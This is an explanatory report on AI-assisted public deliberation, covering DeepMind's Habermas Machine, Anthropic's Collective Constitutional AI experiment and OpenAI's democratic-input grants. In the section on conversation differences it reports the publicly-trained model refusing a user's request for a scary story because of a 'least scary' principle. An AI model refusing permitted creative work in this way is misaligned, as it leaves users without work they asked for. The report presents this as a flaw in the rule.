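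Few participants would have known that the builders had trained the models on earlier participants' preferences, or that they had chosen one social choice rule when another would have given minorities a stronger veto. Someone who knew this might look more closely at a statement they disliked.

Other research shows that people don't always see AI as more objective. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found an "AI penalty" in a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Participants were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI and expected it to be of lower quality. However, they were only imagining the deliberation, and people who have read a fluent, balanced statement may feel differently.

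*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which people discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot labelled as either AI or human. People who saw the AI label considered their partner less neutral, by about half a standard deviation. But within that group, those who believed more strongly that machines are objective also saw the chatbot as more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their beliefs more (0.33). So Cohen and Kugelberg could be right about some participants even if the average person is suspicious of AI.

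None of the seven experiments gave groups identical statements and told some groups that a person wrote them and others that a machine did. That comparison would directly test whether people judge the same statement differently depending on who they think wrote it. The philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra also calls for research on this question in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*.

Tessler and colleagues don't mention the letter in their 2026 essay. They are more concerned with the opposite problem, that people may reject a good result because an algorithm produced it. They propose explaining clearly how the machine works and letting participants see how it has interpreted their views. This would also answer much of Cohen and Kugelberg's worry that people may trust the machine because they don't understand its design choices. But nobody has tested whether participants would still like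 the statements as much if they had this information.

### Is this deliberation in Habermas's sense?

In April 2025 Habermas told the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a post on a blog about his work. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) adds that DeepMind had not obtained his approval. DeepMind replied that it had no plans to use his name again. Habermas died in March 2026, and Alexandros Schism has since written that Habermas fell victim, late in life, to the technocratic ideology he had criticised.

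Habermas's disapproval bears on what the measurements mean, though not on whether they are correct. The team presented the machine as inspired by his theory that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces, whom it includes and what kind of rationality it assumes. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, his objection rests on Habermas's view that consensus is a precondition of the right kind of discussion. Roughly, people need some shared understanding before they can argue at all, but it doesn't follow that they should organise the argument around reaching agreement.

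In two hypothetical groups discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16, four out of five members endorse the same statement. In the first group, someone objected that 16-year-olds would vote as their parents do, and the others gave an answer that the objector accepted. In the second, the statement was worded so carefully that nobody found anything to object to. Only the first group reached agreement through reasons, but nothing in the machine's training favoured that kind of agreement over the second.

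Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design relegates humans to a secondary role. The builders' choices of training data, target and social choice rule reflect a view of what deliberation is for, and participants had no say in those choices. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the criticism to the European Union's citizens' assemblies. They argue that treating democracy's problems as technical ones takes the politics out of them.

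Tessler and colleagues have a partial answer to the charge that the machine forces people to agree, because a group statement can report disagreement as well as agreement. In 2026 they added that the machine's texts are proposals for people to criticise, revise and reject. The critique phase also gives members a real way to object.

When a member objects, the Habermas Machine rewrites the statement, but the people who disagree never have to answer the objection or even learn that someone made it. Sætra thinks technology may be able to optimise the search for consensus, but that deliberation also needs empathy, trust and a willingness to confront conflict. On that view, the experiments are good evidence about a method of drafting statements, but it is a mistake to call that method deliberation.

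### Respect, trust and unequal stakes

Sætra's other main complaint is that the team didn't measure how participants' attitudes to one another changed. Group agreement would go up whether an hour with the machine left people with more respect for those who disagreed with them or just gave them wording that let them ignore the disagreement.

After the sessions, participants often said that they had learned about other viewpoints and liked the process. They usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Tessler and colleagues also point to a 2023 study of Stanford's online Deliberative Polling platform, in which participants rated the quality of discussions with an automated moderator as highly as others rated discussions with human moderators.

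This partly answers Sætra's question about understanding, though people can understand a viewpoint without respecting the person who holds it. A driver can learn why cyclists want the parking spaces removed and think no better of cyclists. Participants were surveyed only at the end, so the surveys can't measure change. In the Stanford study, people talked to each other over video, which the Habermas Machine doesn't allow.

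Tessler and colleagues call it an empirical question whether a good proposal, and people's long-term acceptance of it, depends on trust and empathy between participants. They also argue that comparisons with in-person meetings should include everyone who can't attend, since a method that reaches many more people might be worth some loss of personal contact. Whether it is worth it probably depends on the purpose, since two communities recovering from violence need more empathy than a committee agreeing on the wording of a policy.

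Spang and Coeckelbergh raise a different problem in *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, an e-letter to *Science*, which screens e-letters but doesn't edit them. The machine's simulated election counts every member equally, however much the question affects them. In a discussion of free childcare, a single parent counts as much as someone who has no children and doesn't plan to have any. The builders could change the social choice rule to give some people more weight, but deciding who has most at stake is harder, and people in the group are likely to disagree about that too.

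### Replications and later experiments

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. Tessler and colleagues report that they replicated their own findings in the virtual assembly, using the same system and a different sample. They see no reason to think the findings are specific to the UK, but they haven't tested the machine elsewhere.

Other researchers have reused the data, which the team made public. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies how vulnerable and how robust language models are when they process written opinions, using those of 1,034 people from a 2023 UK experiment with the same stages. Work like this can reveal weaknesses in the software, but without new participants it can't show whether another group would prefer the statements or move closer together.

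*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared AI and human mediators in a different setting, that of disputes. Someone walked away from 26 of 55 disputes with an AI mediator (47.3%) and 29 of 50 with a human mediator (58.0%), but with so few disputes, this gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence on emotion is stronger. Disputants expressed less negative emotion just after the AI mediator's messages than just before them, while human mediators' messages had no such effect. Where a deal could benefit both sides, disputants with an AI mediator also gained more in total.

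Those studies involved negotiations, in which each side wants something from the other, not political discussions. They are still relevant to the 56% result because they give some independent support to the idea that AI can do parts of a mediator's job at least as well as a person. They also measured how disputants expressed themselves during the negotiations, while the Habermas Machine experiments didn't measure this during their discussions.

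*Beyond Moderation*, from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, tests a design that responds more directly to the critics. In this design, called "Dynamic Deliberation", people discuss a question with one another online, and between rounds an AI writes consensus statements for them to vote on. The AI then suggests what to discuss next to help the group refine and extend the agreement it has reached so far. The researchers report that participants had more nuanced conversations and preferred both the conversations and their outcomes, with the strongest effects among people who started with the most extreme views.

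## What happened when 1,000 Americans wrote rules for an AI model?

About 1,000 Americans agreed on rules that made up a list of 75 principles for a chatbot. In 2023 Anthropic trained an experimental model on the list, and it showed slightly less social bias than a model trained on the company's own principles. Anthropic later used one idea from the public in its released Claude 3 models. It ran the project, Collective Constitutional AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), and nearly all the evidence comes from those two organisations.

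### Training a model on written principles

Developers often train chatbots by having people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. In constitutional training, which Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, a model does much of this comparing, guided by a written list of principles known as a constitution:

1. The model writes two responses to a prompt from a large database.
2. A grader model picks the response that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".
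3. The grader's choices train a preference model, which learns to score responses.
4. The chatbot learns to write responses that get high scores.

The chatbot also uses the principles to criticise and revise its own drafts, as Fortune (2026) reports.

The principles are in ordinary English, so people with no technical training can propose them. But in 2023, Anthropic's staff had written all 58 of Claude's principles, drawing on sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When Anthropic announced the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, it called its role in choosing the model's values "outsized".

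### Who took part

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the experiment. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. It couldn't match them by race because its tools didn't track race.

The team invited only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screening, participants had submitted spam and off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than having recently read and talked about AI. The sample therefore represents Americans who were already following the subject, although chatbots affect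 other people too.

The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" Participants learned that the researchers would use the rules to instruct a chatbot directly, and that their votes would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. They voted on statements in a modified version of Polis and could add their own after casting 30 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants deliberate with one another could produce a more reflective public voice.

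Staff started the conversation with 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by the company's constitution. Nine of the 21 recur in the public constitution, either alone or merged with participants' statements, and five of those nine were inspired by the company's constitution. One public principle, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", is identical to one of Anthropic's. This suggests that the seeds influenced the result, although Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that they made a material difference, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them. As with insurance in Taiwan's Uber conversation, participants voted for ideas that staff had thought of first.

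### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. CIP moderated alone, using criteria it had set in advance with Anthropic. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, technically infeasible, or about what the product could do rather than what values it should have. It also reworded some badly phrased statements, for example changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

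CIP removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution couldn't give the model that ability. That was a reasonable description of a chatbot in 2023, but whether an AI should inform on its users is also a question about values, and the public constitution has no rule on it.

The participants cast 38,252 votes, and Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people. The groups add up to 1,094 people rather than 1,002 because Anthropic took these counts from data that still included participants it later removed as invalid. The reported average of 34 votes per person also doesn't match 1,002 participants, which would give 38. With either average, the typical participant voted on no more than about one in seven of the 275 statements.

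Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. The median score was 0.70, and the scores had no obvious cut-off. So the team counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, found 95, and accepted the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. This set the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85% agreement in each group. They matched the number because they thought training was more likely to work on a constitution of similar length and density.

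Three people then merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't gain weight in training only because several participants had submitted it. But Anthropic's own constitution repeats itself, using the word "harmless" six times, so its repeated ideas kept the extra weight that merging took away from the public's. Anthropic says that staff debated the decision to merge and aren't sure it was right.

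Staff also reworded each statement as an instruction to the grader. Turning "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful" changed little. Other changes mattered more. Participants had agreed that AI should never control humans, which became "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." This turned a prohibition into a comparison between two responses, so the grader would still pick one if both were unacceptable.

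### What the staff decided

Participants supplied most of the statements and all of the votes. Besides moderating, merging, rewording and setting the cut-off, staff decided:

- **Whom to ask.** They considered recruiting through social media advertisements or through groups such as Black in AI before choosing a national sample.
- **Which software to use.** They had built a prototype with a different tool, All Our Ideas, and abandoned it at the last minute.
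- **How much each principle counted.** All 75 counted equally, whatever their support.
- **What to do when principles conflict.** They left this to the model.
- **Which prompts to train on.** They used the same ones for both constitutions, which Anthropic later called "likely a mistake" because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of them.
- **How to balance harmlessness against helpfulness.** The first models answered "hey" by apologising for harmful earlier responses, so staff gave the harmlessness data less weight.
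- **How to test the models.**

Anthropic and CIP published these decisions along with their data and code, which is more than most organisers of Polis consultations do. Outsiders can therefore check things like the influence of the seed statements. Anthropic doubted that the team could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors. A community that wanted its own model would probably need similar help.

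### How the two constitutions differ

The team labelled every principle in each constitution with a word or two and found that roughly half the concepts overlapped. Some of this overlap came from the seed statements. Anthropic's first example of the overlap is a public principle about the rights to freedom, equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. Its staff wrote that statement, taking inspiration from the company's constitution.

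| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Number of principles | 75 | 58 |
| More emphasis on | Objectivity, balance, accessibility, and good behaviour to encourage | Harmful behaviour to avoid, non-Western audiences, and AI's own desires and power |
| No close match in the other | Being accessible to people with disabilities, being creative | Being suitable for children, not seeming to have medical authority |

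Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* gives both sets of principles in full, and they treat the dangers of advanced AI differently. The company's last 15 principles deal with threats to humanity and with whether an AI appears to want power, self-preservation or an identity of its own. The public's list has only a few rules of this kind, including one against threatening humanity and one asking for "the least jealousy towards humans". Two of the seed statements left out of the public's list were that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives and that it should act in support of democracy.

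Two other seed statements failed because the opinion groups disagreed about them. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The public constitution tells the model to encourage the common good and to respect human autonomy, but it has no rule for when the two conflict, because the groups disagreed about the statements that would have supplied one.

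Many of the statements were hard to oppose, which weakens the team's conclusion that public participation "could potentially transcend partisan divides". The team measured division with an index that is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when agree and disagree votes are equal. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a split of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passes. But the constitution includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most worthwhile", which both sides of almost any political dispute could accept.

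*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, praises the result as a step towards more democratic AI, but describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus protects the smaller of the two opinion groups, but not a minority whose members are spread across both and need a rule that others don't care about. People with disabilities could easily have been in that position, but enough of the other participants supported them.

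### Did the public's model behave differently?

The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data and the number of training steps. Both models were the size of Claude Instant, a small model that Anthropic was selling at the time. The public's model scored 72.3% on a test of language understanding and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the company's model.

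Paid raters who had not written the rules talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. The models did not differ significantly in helpfulness. On harm, they differed by 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which means that one model would win about 53% of comparisons. It's unclear which one, because Huang and colleagues label the scores "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, and interpret them as showing that the company's model was slightly more helpful. They call the gap only just significant, whereas Anthropic had reported no significant difference.

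#### Social bias

The most positive finding came from the Bias Benchmark for QA, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. Some questions don't contain enough information to answer. One might mention a disabled and a non-disabled employee and ask which did bad work. The right answer is that there is no way to know, and a model that names the disabled employee is using a stereotype.

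The public's model was less biased than the company's on all nine social dimensions, with the largest reductions for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues show the sizes of the reductions only as bars in a chart. Anthropic described the difference as "clear but small". The later paper concludes more enthusiastically that the experiment "validates" the ability of public participation to reduce bias.

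The experiment can't show that public participation caused the improvement. The team tested two documents, and the public's was also longer than the company's, encouraged good behaviour more often, and put more emphasis on impartiality. A model that has learned to avoid taking sides may answer "I can't tell" more often, which is the right response to the ambiguous questions. If so, a staff member could have produced the same improvement by adding a few lines about impartiality and disability.

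The team also trained only one model of each kind, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if it repeated the training. The results on all nine dimensions come from the same two models, so they aren't independent confirmations. The public's model was less biased than the released Claude Instant 1.2 on only six of the nine, but those two models differ in other ways that make the comparison hard to interpret.

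Still, the public wrote a principle about disability, a subject staff had not written one for. If that principle contributed to the result, the process was useful because the public added something the experts had missed.

#### Political leaning

The team also compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of Americans of different political views. Both models' answers were slightly but significantly closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives'. The answers of the public's model were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every political group's answers than the other model's were.

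The model trained on the public's rules resembled the public less. Huang and colleagues think this is because the rules emphasised impartiality, which led the model to decline to give an opinion more often. This is compatible with what participants asked for, since people can want a chatbot to stay out of politics without wanting it to share their politics.

#### Differences in conversation

Two of the researchers wrote prompts designed to bring out differences, so their examples show that the models could answer differently, but not how often they did. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the company's model said it had no view on such claims, while the public's model explained why the landings were real. When asked about banning dogfights, the company's model changed the subject, while the public's model said they should be banned because they are cruel.

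Other examples show how a short rule can go wrong when a model applies it to a real request. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary." When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while the company's model wrote one. People who voted for this rule may not have meant to stop the AI from writing scary stories when users ask for them.

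The public's model also wrote that it could learn new things and got smarter with more data. This fits a principle that favours responses showing "learning from mistakes and improvement", but a chatbot doesn't learn from its conversations in that way, and the company's model wrote that it doesn't. The same constitution repeatedly requires truthfulness, but participants had approved each rule separately and never had to decide which should take priority when rules conflicted.

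Neither the examples nor the tests directly measure whether the model followed the public's rules. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on designing constitutions, still describes how far models follow specific principles as an open question. The published accounts also don't report asking the 1,002 participants whether they liked the resulting model.

### Did Anthropic use the public's rules?

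CIP called the trial a success and hoped that developers would build such processes into their main models. Anthropic did so only to a small extent. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from the project, which tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the same as in May 2023. About half of the public's ideas were already in the company's constitution, which means it adopted one of the few dozen that were new.

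The public's influence here was small, but it is unusually easy to trace. None of the 21 seed statements mentioned disability, and neither did Anthropic's list. Staff merged three statements from the conversation, which led to a change in a product Anthropic released. The influence of Polis on Taiwan's Uber rules is much harder to establish. Anthropic also credits the new principle with reducing stereotype bias, but this can't be confirmed from the 2023 experiment, which changed the whole constitution at once.

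In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains the company's reasoning to Claude. *Claude's Constitution* names Amanda Askell, an Anthropic employee, as its main author and credits contributions from other people inside and outside the company and from several Claude models. In the announcement, Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but doesn't mention the 2023 project or any new public vote.

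Anthropic has since consulted more widely, though with invited thinkers rather than the general public. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes the company's talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Nobody had chosen these participants to represent others, but Anthropic hoped the talks "might inform" the constitution. One conversation, about how a mentor can act as a person's conscience, led staff to give Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved much less in several internal tests, although the staff don't know whether the reminder or the pause to use the tool made the difference.

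The new format also makes it harder to repeat the 2023 method. Anthropic gave up standalone principles because it believes models use better judgement when they understand the reasons for a rule, and Polis produces statements without reasons. A process in which participants argued and wrote down why they agreed would suit the new document better, but it would take them much more time.

Who decides is also unsettled. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it's too early to make the constitution hard to amend, but notes that Anthropic doesn't say who has the power to amend it. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving some of that power to a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans. They would train for three months and then select three constitutions, and the federal government would buy only models that followed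 one of them. This would give the council real influence over AI companies, which the 1,002 participants never had. But the council would choose among drafts rather than write its own. A draft from the general public would need 100,000 signatures, so AI companies and research organisations would probably write most of them.

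## What did OpenAI's ten democratic-input grants produce?

OpenAI's grants produced ten prototypes for consulting the public about AI. Two teams reported that at least three-quarters of the Americans who took part approved of the results, though most of the questions were about how a chatbot should talk to people. OpenAI had said at the outset that the results wouldn't bind it. Its later work on public input used a different method with less deliberation.

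### Ten grants of $100,000

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and then decides by a transparent procedure. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, publish its code, and report by 20 October, about three months after the planned selection date.

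OpenAI supplied a list of possible questions, such as when a chatbot may give medical advice. It limited the programme to model behaviour so that it could change a model as participants recommended and compare the versions. It also said that improving the process mattered more than the answers, and that the experiments were not meant to be binding, "at least for now".

Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. A committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts chose ten teams, whose members came from 12 countries. OpenAI published its conclusions in January 2024 in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*.

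The teams evaluated their own methods, as did the builders of Polis and the Habermas Machine. Aviv Ovadya and Ryan Lowe, who helped write the reports with the highest approval figures, also appear in OpenAI's acknowledgements for the programme, and Lowe worked at OpenAI for most of his project.

The table gives participant numbers from the teams' own reports. A dash means that the list of projects published by OpenAI gives no number.

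| Project | Method | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Dialogues | Public input, AI drafting, expert editing and a public vote | 1,500 to 1,600 for each of three policies | 75% to 81% support for the policies |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | A chatbot interviews people about their values, and participants judge which values are wiser | 500 | 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position |
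| Recursive Public (vTaiwan and Chatham House) | Linked Polis conversations in which participants propose the agenda | 1,067 in three groups | Wide agreement on priorities, much less on a specific dilemma |
| Case Law for AI Policy | Experts and the public judge specific cases, which serve as precedents | – | A way of describing cases by the features experts consider relevant |
| Deliberation at Scale | Small groups talk on video calls that an AI facilitates | – | Participants came away more confident that the public can help guide AI |
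| Aligned | Large-scale voting, with an algorithm like the one behind Community Notes on X | – | A method for finding guidelines that opposing groups support |
| Generative Social Choice | A language model condenses many opinions into a few representative statements | – | A mathematical guarantee of fair representation |
| Inclusive.AI | Members of underserved groups spread voting tokens across statements | – | People found voting fairer when it recorded strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say |
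| Rappler | Online and in-person discussions in the Philippines, with human or AI moderators | More than a dozen consultations | At least 95 policy ideas, and a preference for human moderators |
| Ubuntu-AI | A platform that pays African artists whose work helps train AI | – | A working design for paying contributors |

### Collective Dialogues: drafting a policy in two weeks

The Collective Dialogues team wanted to produce a short written policy that a company could use and that had majority support in every large section of the public. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how they did this for medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines. Andrew Konya is a co-founder of Remesh, the platform the team used.

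Each policy took about two weeks and went through five steps:

1. Between 250 and 300 Americans learned about the issue, wrote answers to open questions and voted on one another's answers.
2. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, turned the most widely supported answers into draft clauses.
3. Experts, such as doctors, suggested corrections.
4. Another 250 to 300 people criticised the revised policy and gave reasons for and against it.
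5. A further 1,000 people read the final policy with those reasons, and voted on each clause and on the whole.

Participants can't each vote on hundreds of answers, so Remesh, unlike Polis, predicts the missing votes using a language model and a statistical model of how similarly people vote.

To choose among the answers, the team ranked them by bridging agreement, the lowest level of agreement in any demographic group. GPT-4 then estimated, from 0 to 1, how strongly the best supporting answer justified each draft clause, and the software multiplied this estimate by the answer's bridging agreement to score the clause. In the team's example, a clause on reputable sources scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. GPT-4 typically wrote 30 to 40 clauses, and the organisers picked 7 to 15 by hand.

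Recruiting participants cost between $9,500 and $12,000 per policy. Konya and colleagues compare this with citizens' assemblies, which can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The price comparison is fair, but these participants never spoke to one another, whereas assembly members spend days together.

The final votes were high in every demographic group the team measured:

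| Support for the policy (%) | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 75 | 81 | 78 |
| Democrats | 78 | 85 | 87 |
| Independents | 72 | 79 | 76 |
| Republicans | 74 | 77 | 72 |
| Men | 80 | 82 | 82 |
| Women | 70 | 79 | 75 |
| High school education or less | 70 | 79 | 76 |
| College degree | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Lowest figure in any group | 70 | 75 | 72 |

These figures depend on which groups the team compared. Participants were much more enthusiastic about AI than the public. In the vote on medical advice, 31% of participants were more excited than concerned about AI, and 26% were more concerned than excited. In a national survey by the Pew Research Center, the shares were 10% and 52%. The policy had the support of 87% of the excited participants but 54% of the concerned ones. If the team had also compared groups by their attitude to AI, the lowest support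 in any group for the medical advice policy would have been 54% instead of 70%.

Konya and colleagues acknowledge this problem and estimate that true support could be as much as 10 points lower. Weighting their figures by Pew's shares gives about 66% support. That is still a clear majority, but just over half of the people worried about AI approved, and they have the most reason to care about rules for it.

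Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%, and the clauses with the least support tended to be those that made a specific decision. On medical advice, 63% backed a clause under which the AI would offer scientific information but no diagnosis or treatment advice, and 64% backed the doctors' proposed ranking of medical evidence by reliability. The promise to update the guidelines regularly, which doesn't specify how a chatbot should answer, averaged 85% support across the three policies.

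In a recording of the grantees' demonstration day, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), one of the team's speakers said it was unclear whether support in the earlier results was broad only because the issue "wasn't that contentious". The team then chose vaccines to test the process on a divisive subject. The vaccine policy had the support of 72% of Republicans, 15 points below Democrats. However, the policy covers what a chatbot should say about vaccines, and people who disagree about compulsory vaccination can agree that a chatbot should cite its sources.

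Some evidence suggests that participants changed their minds. The share who thought the public had useful insights for guiding AI rose in every dialogue where the team asked before and after, and support for each policy rose once people had gone through its clauses. There was no control group, so participants may have been giving the answers the organisers hoped for.

GPT-4 also compared the policies with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found no conflicts. But it judged 73% to 87% of the pairs of clauses and rights to be unrelated, depending on the policy, so this was an easy test to pass.

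### Democratic Fine-Tuning: asking which value is wiser

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team thought voting on statements was the wrong starting point, because people who approve the same sentence may mean different things by it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) criticise Anthropic's public constitution on these grounds in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* The team wanted to find the values behind people's opinions and then ask which were wiser.

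They define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. The idea comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but that is only a practical requirement. Wanting a place where they can talk intimately reflects a value.

A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, balanced by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and somebody asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

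If a participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves, or about people they admired. It then wrote a "values card" that summarised what they paid attention to, and they could edit the card. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who began with statements like "Abortion is murder".

GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the software drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network, the "moral graph", had 85 values and 100 arrows.

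The team ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links between them. If 40 people think value A is wiser than B, and 40 others think D is wiser than A, a simple vote count ties A and D. PageRank puts D first because it passes A's support from the comparison with B on to D.

The participants liked the process:

- 89.1% felt it represented them well.
- 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position on the graph, after seeing a neighbouring value that others considered wiser and one they considered less wise.
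- 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants.
- 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values.

The team also ran two Polis conversations with 300 people each, one of which repeated Anthropic's question. Participants rated the values process higher than Polis on every question about legitimacy. The comparison is useful, but a personal interview that ends with a flattering summary of one's values may be more pleasant than voting on strangers' statements, whatever the quality of the result.

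The main weakness is that participants judged each change after reading a story about it by GPT-4, which Klingefjord and colleagues had instructed to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A fair test would show some participants a story in which the same person moves in the opposite direction. If most of them also called that change wiser, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than anyone's values.

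People may also disagree about whether the interviews reveal what participants really think. One participant wrote that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The winning value in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which tells ChatGPT to consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as getting past ideology to something deeper. An opponent of abortion could reply that the belief that abortion is murder was the deeper conviction, and that leaving the decision to the girl's conscience concedes the point in dispute. The high ratings for fairness are evidence against this objection, but they don't show what those participants thought they had agreed to.

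The team also claims that wiser values emerge as more people take part. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of these (22%). As the team added participants, this value rose in the PageRank ranking, while its rank by simple votes fell slightly. The team hoped for this result, but it covers one value on one question, and the team chose experience of abortion as its measure of expertise.

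When the paper came out in 2024, nobody had shown that people would prefer a model trained on the graph. Klingefjord later sought money to train an open model, and his fundraising page, *Wise AI*, lists a completed grant of $5,550.

### Recursive Public: who sets the agenda?

In Collective Dialogues and Democratic Fine-Tuning, the organisers chose the questions. A third team, made up of vTaiwan, the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, wanted participants to decide what to discuss. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which one consultation identifies the priorities, later ones examine the contested points, and AI summaries carry the results from group to group.

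The team ran Polis conversations with an international group of 528 people, a youth group of 327 and a Taiwanese group of 212, recruited through networks, newsletters and social media. The international group came from 52 countries, but 52% lived in the UK, about 65% were men, and half worked in or around AI. Devine and colleagues defend this recruitment method with the principle vTaiwan used for Uber, that people with a stake in an issue should take part. But billions of people have a stake in AI, and a network of volunteers reaches few of them.

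The participants agreed widely on priorities. Of 389 statements about them, 307 had at least 70% agreement and 171 had at least 90%. Participants wanted various stakeholders involved in regulation, more transparency, and attention to AI's environmental impact. A speaker at the demonstration day reported that the pursuit of superintelligence and a focus on existential risk were much more divisive.

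Agreement was rarer on the specific question of whether a chatbot's answers about subjects like women's rights and LGBTQ rights should change with local law and culture. Only 2 of 51 statements reached 70% in the youth group, compared with 43 of 75 in the Taiwanese group. Devine and colleagues conclude that public agreement on broad questions may break down over narrower ones. The groups differed as well as the questions, so the questions may not fully explain the gap, but the Collective Dialogues clauses show a similar pattern.

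The votes on this dilemma were also hard to turn into a rule, because two opposing policies both had majority support. The team used Anthropic's Claude to sort statements into themes. Statements that AI should follow universal principles received 281 agree votes and 86 disagree votes (77% agreement), while statements that AI should adapt to local context received 255 and 104 (71%). On individual statements, participants rejected having ChatGPT follow the laws of countries that don't respect human rights, by 195 votes to 74, but supported having it reflect religious traditions in very religious countries, by 144 to 106.

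Participants had less control over the agenda than the process was designed to give them. OpenAI had already listed the question about human rights and local culture, in almost the same words, in its call for applications. Participants set priorities in the opening stage, but they didn't write the question that the team examined in depth.

The cycle also remained largely untested. Devine and colleagues write that they would need more time to see how the results of one consultation could feed into another. They also acknowledge that, unlike vTaiwan's usual process, their pilot had no decision-maker at the end, and they recommend connecting future consultations to those in power.

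### What OpenAI says it learned

One lesson OpenAI drew from the ten projects was that public opinion often changed, "even day-to-day". If so, companies would have to consult often, or look for convictions that change more slowly. But OpenAI doesn't say how large the changes were or whether the same people had changed their minds. Two random samples of 250 people can differ by almost nine percentage points by chance, even if nobody has changed their view.

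Most teams also struggled to recruit people with poor internet access. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, as in Collective Dialogues. Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, transcribed its discussions with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software. Some transcription errors significantly changed the meaning of what people had said in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, and counting the votes carefully afterwards can't correct such errors.

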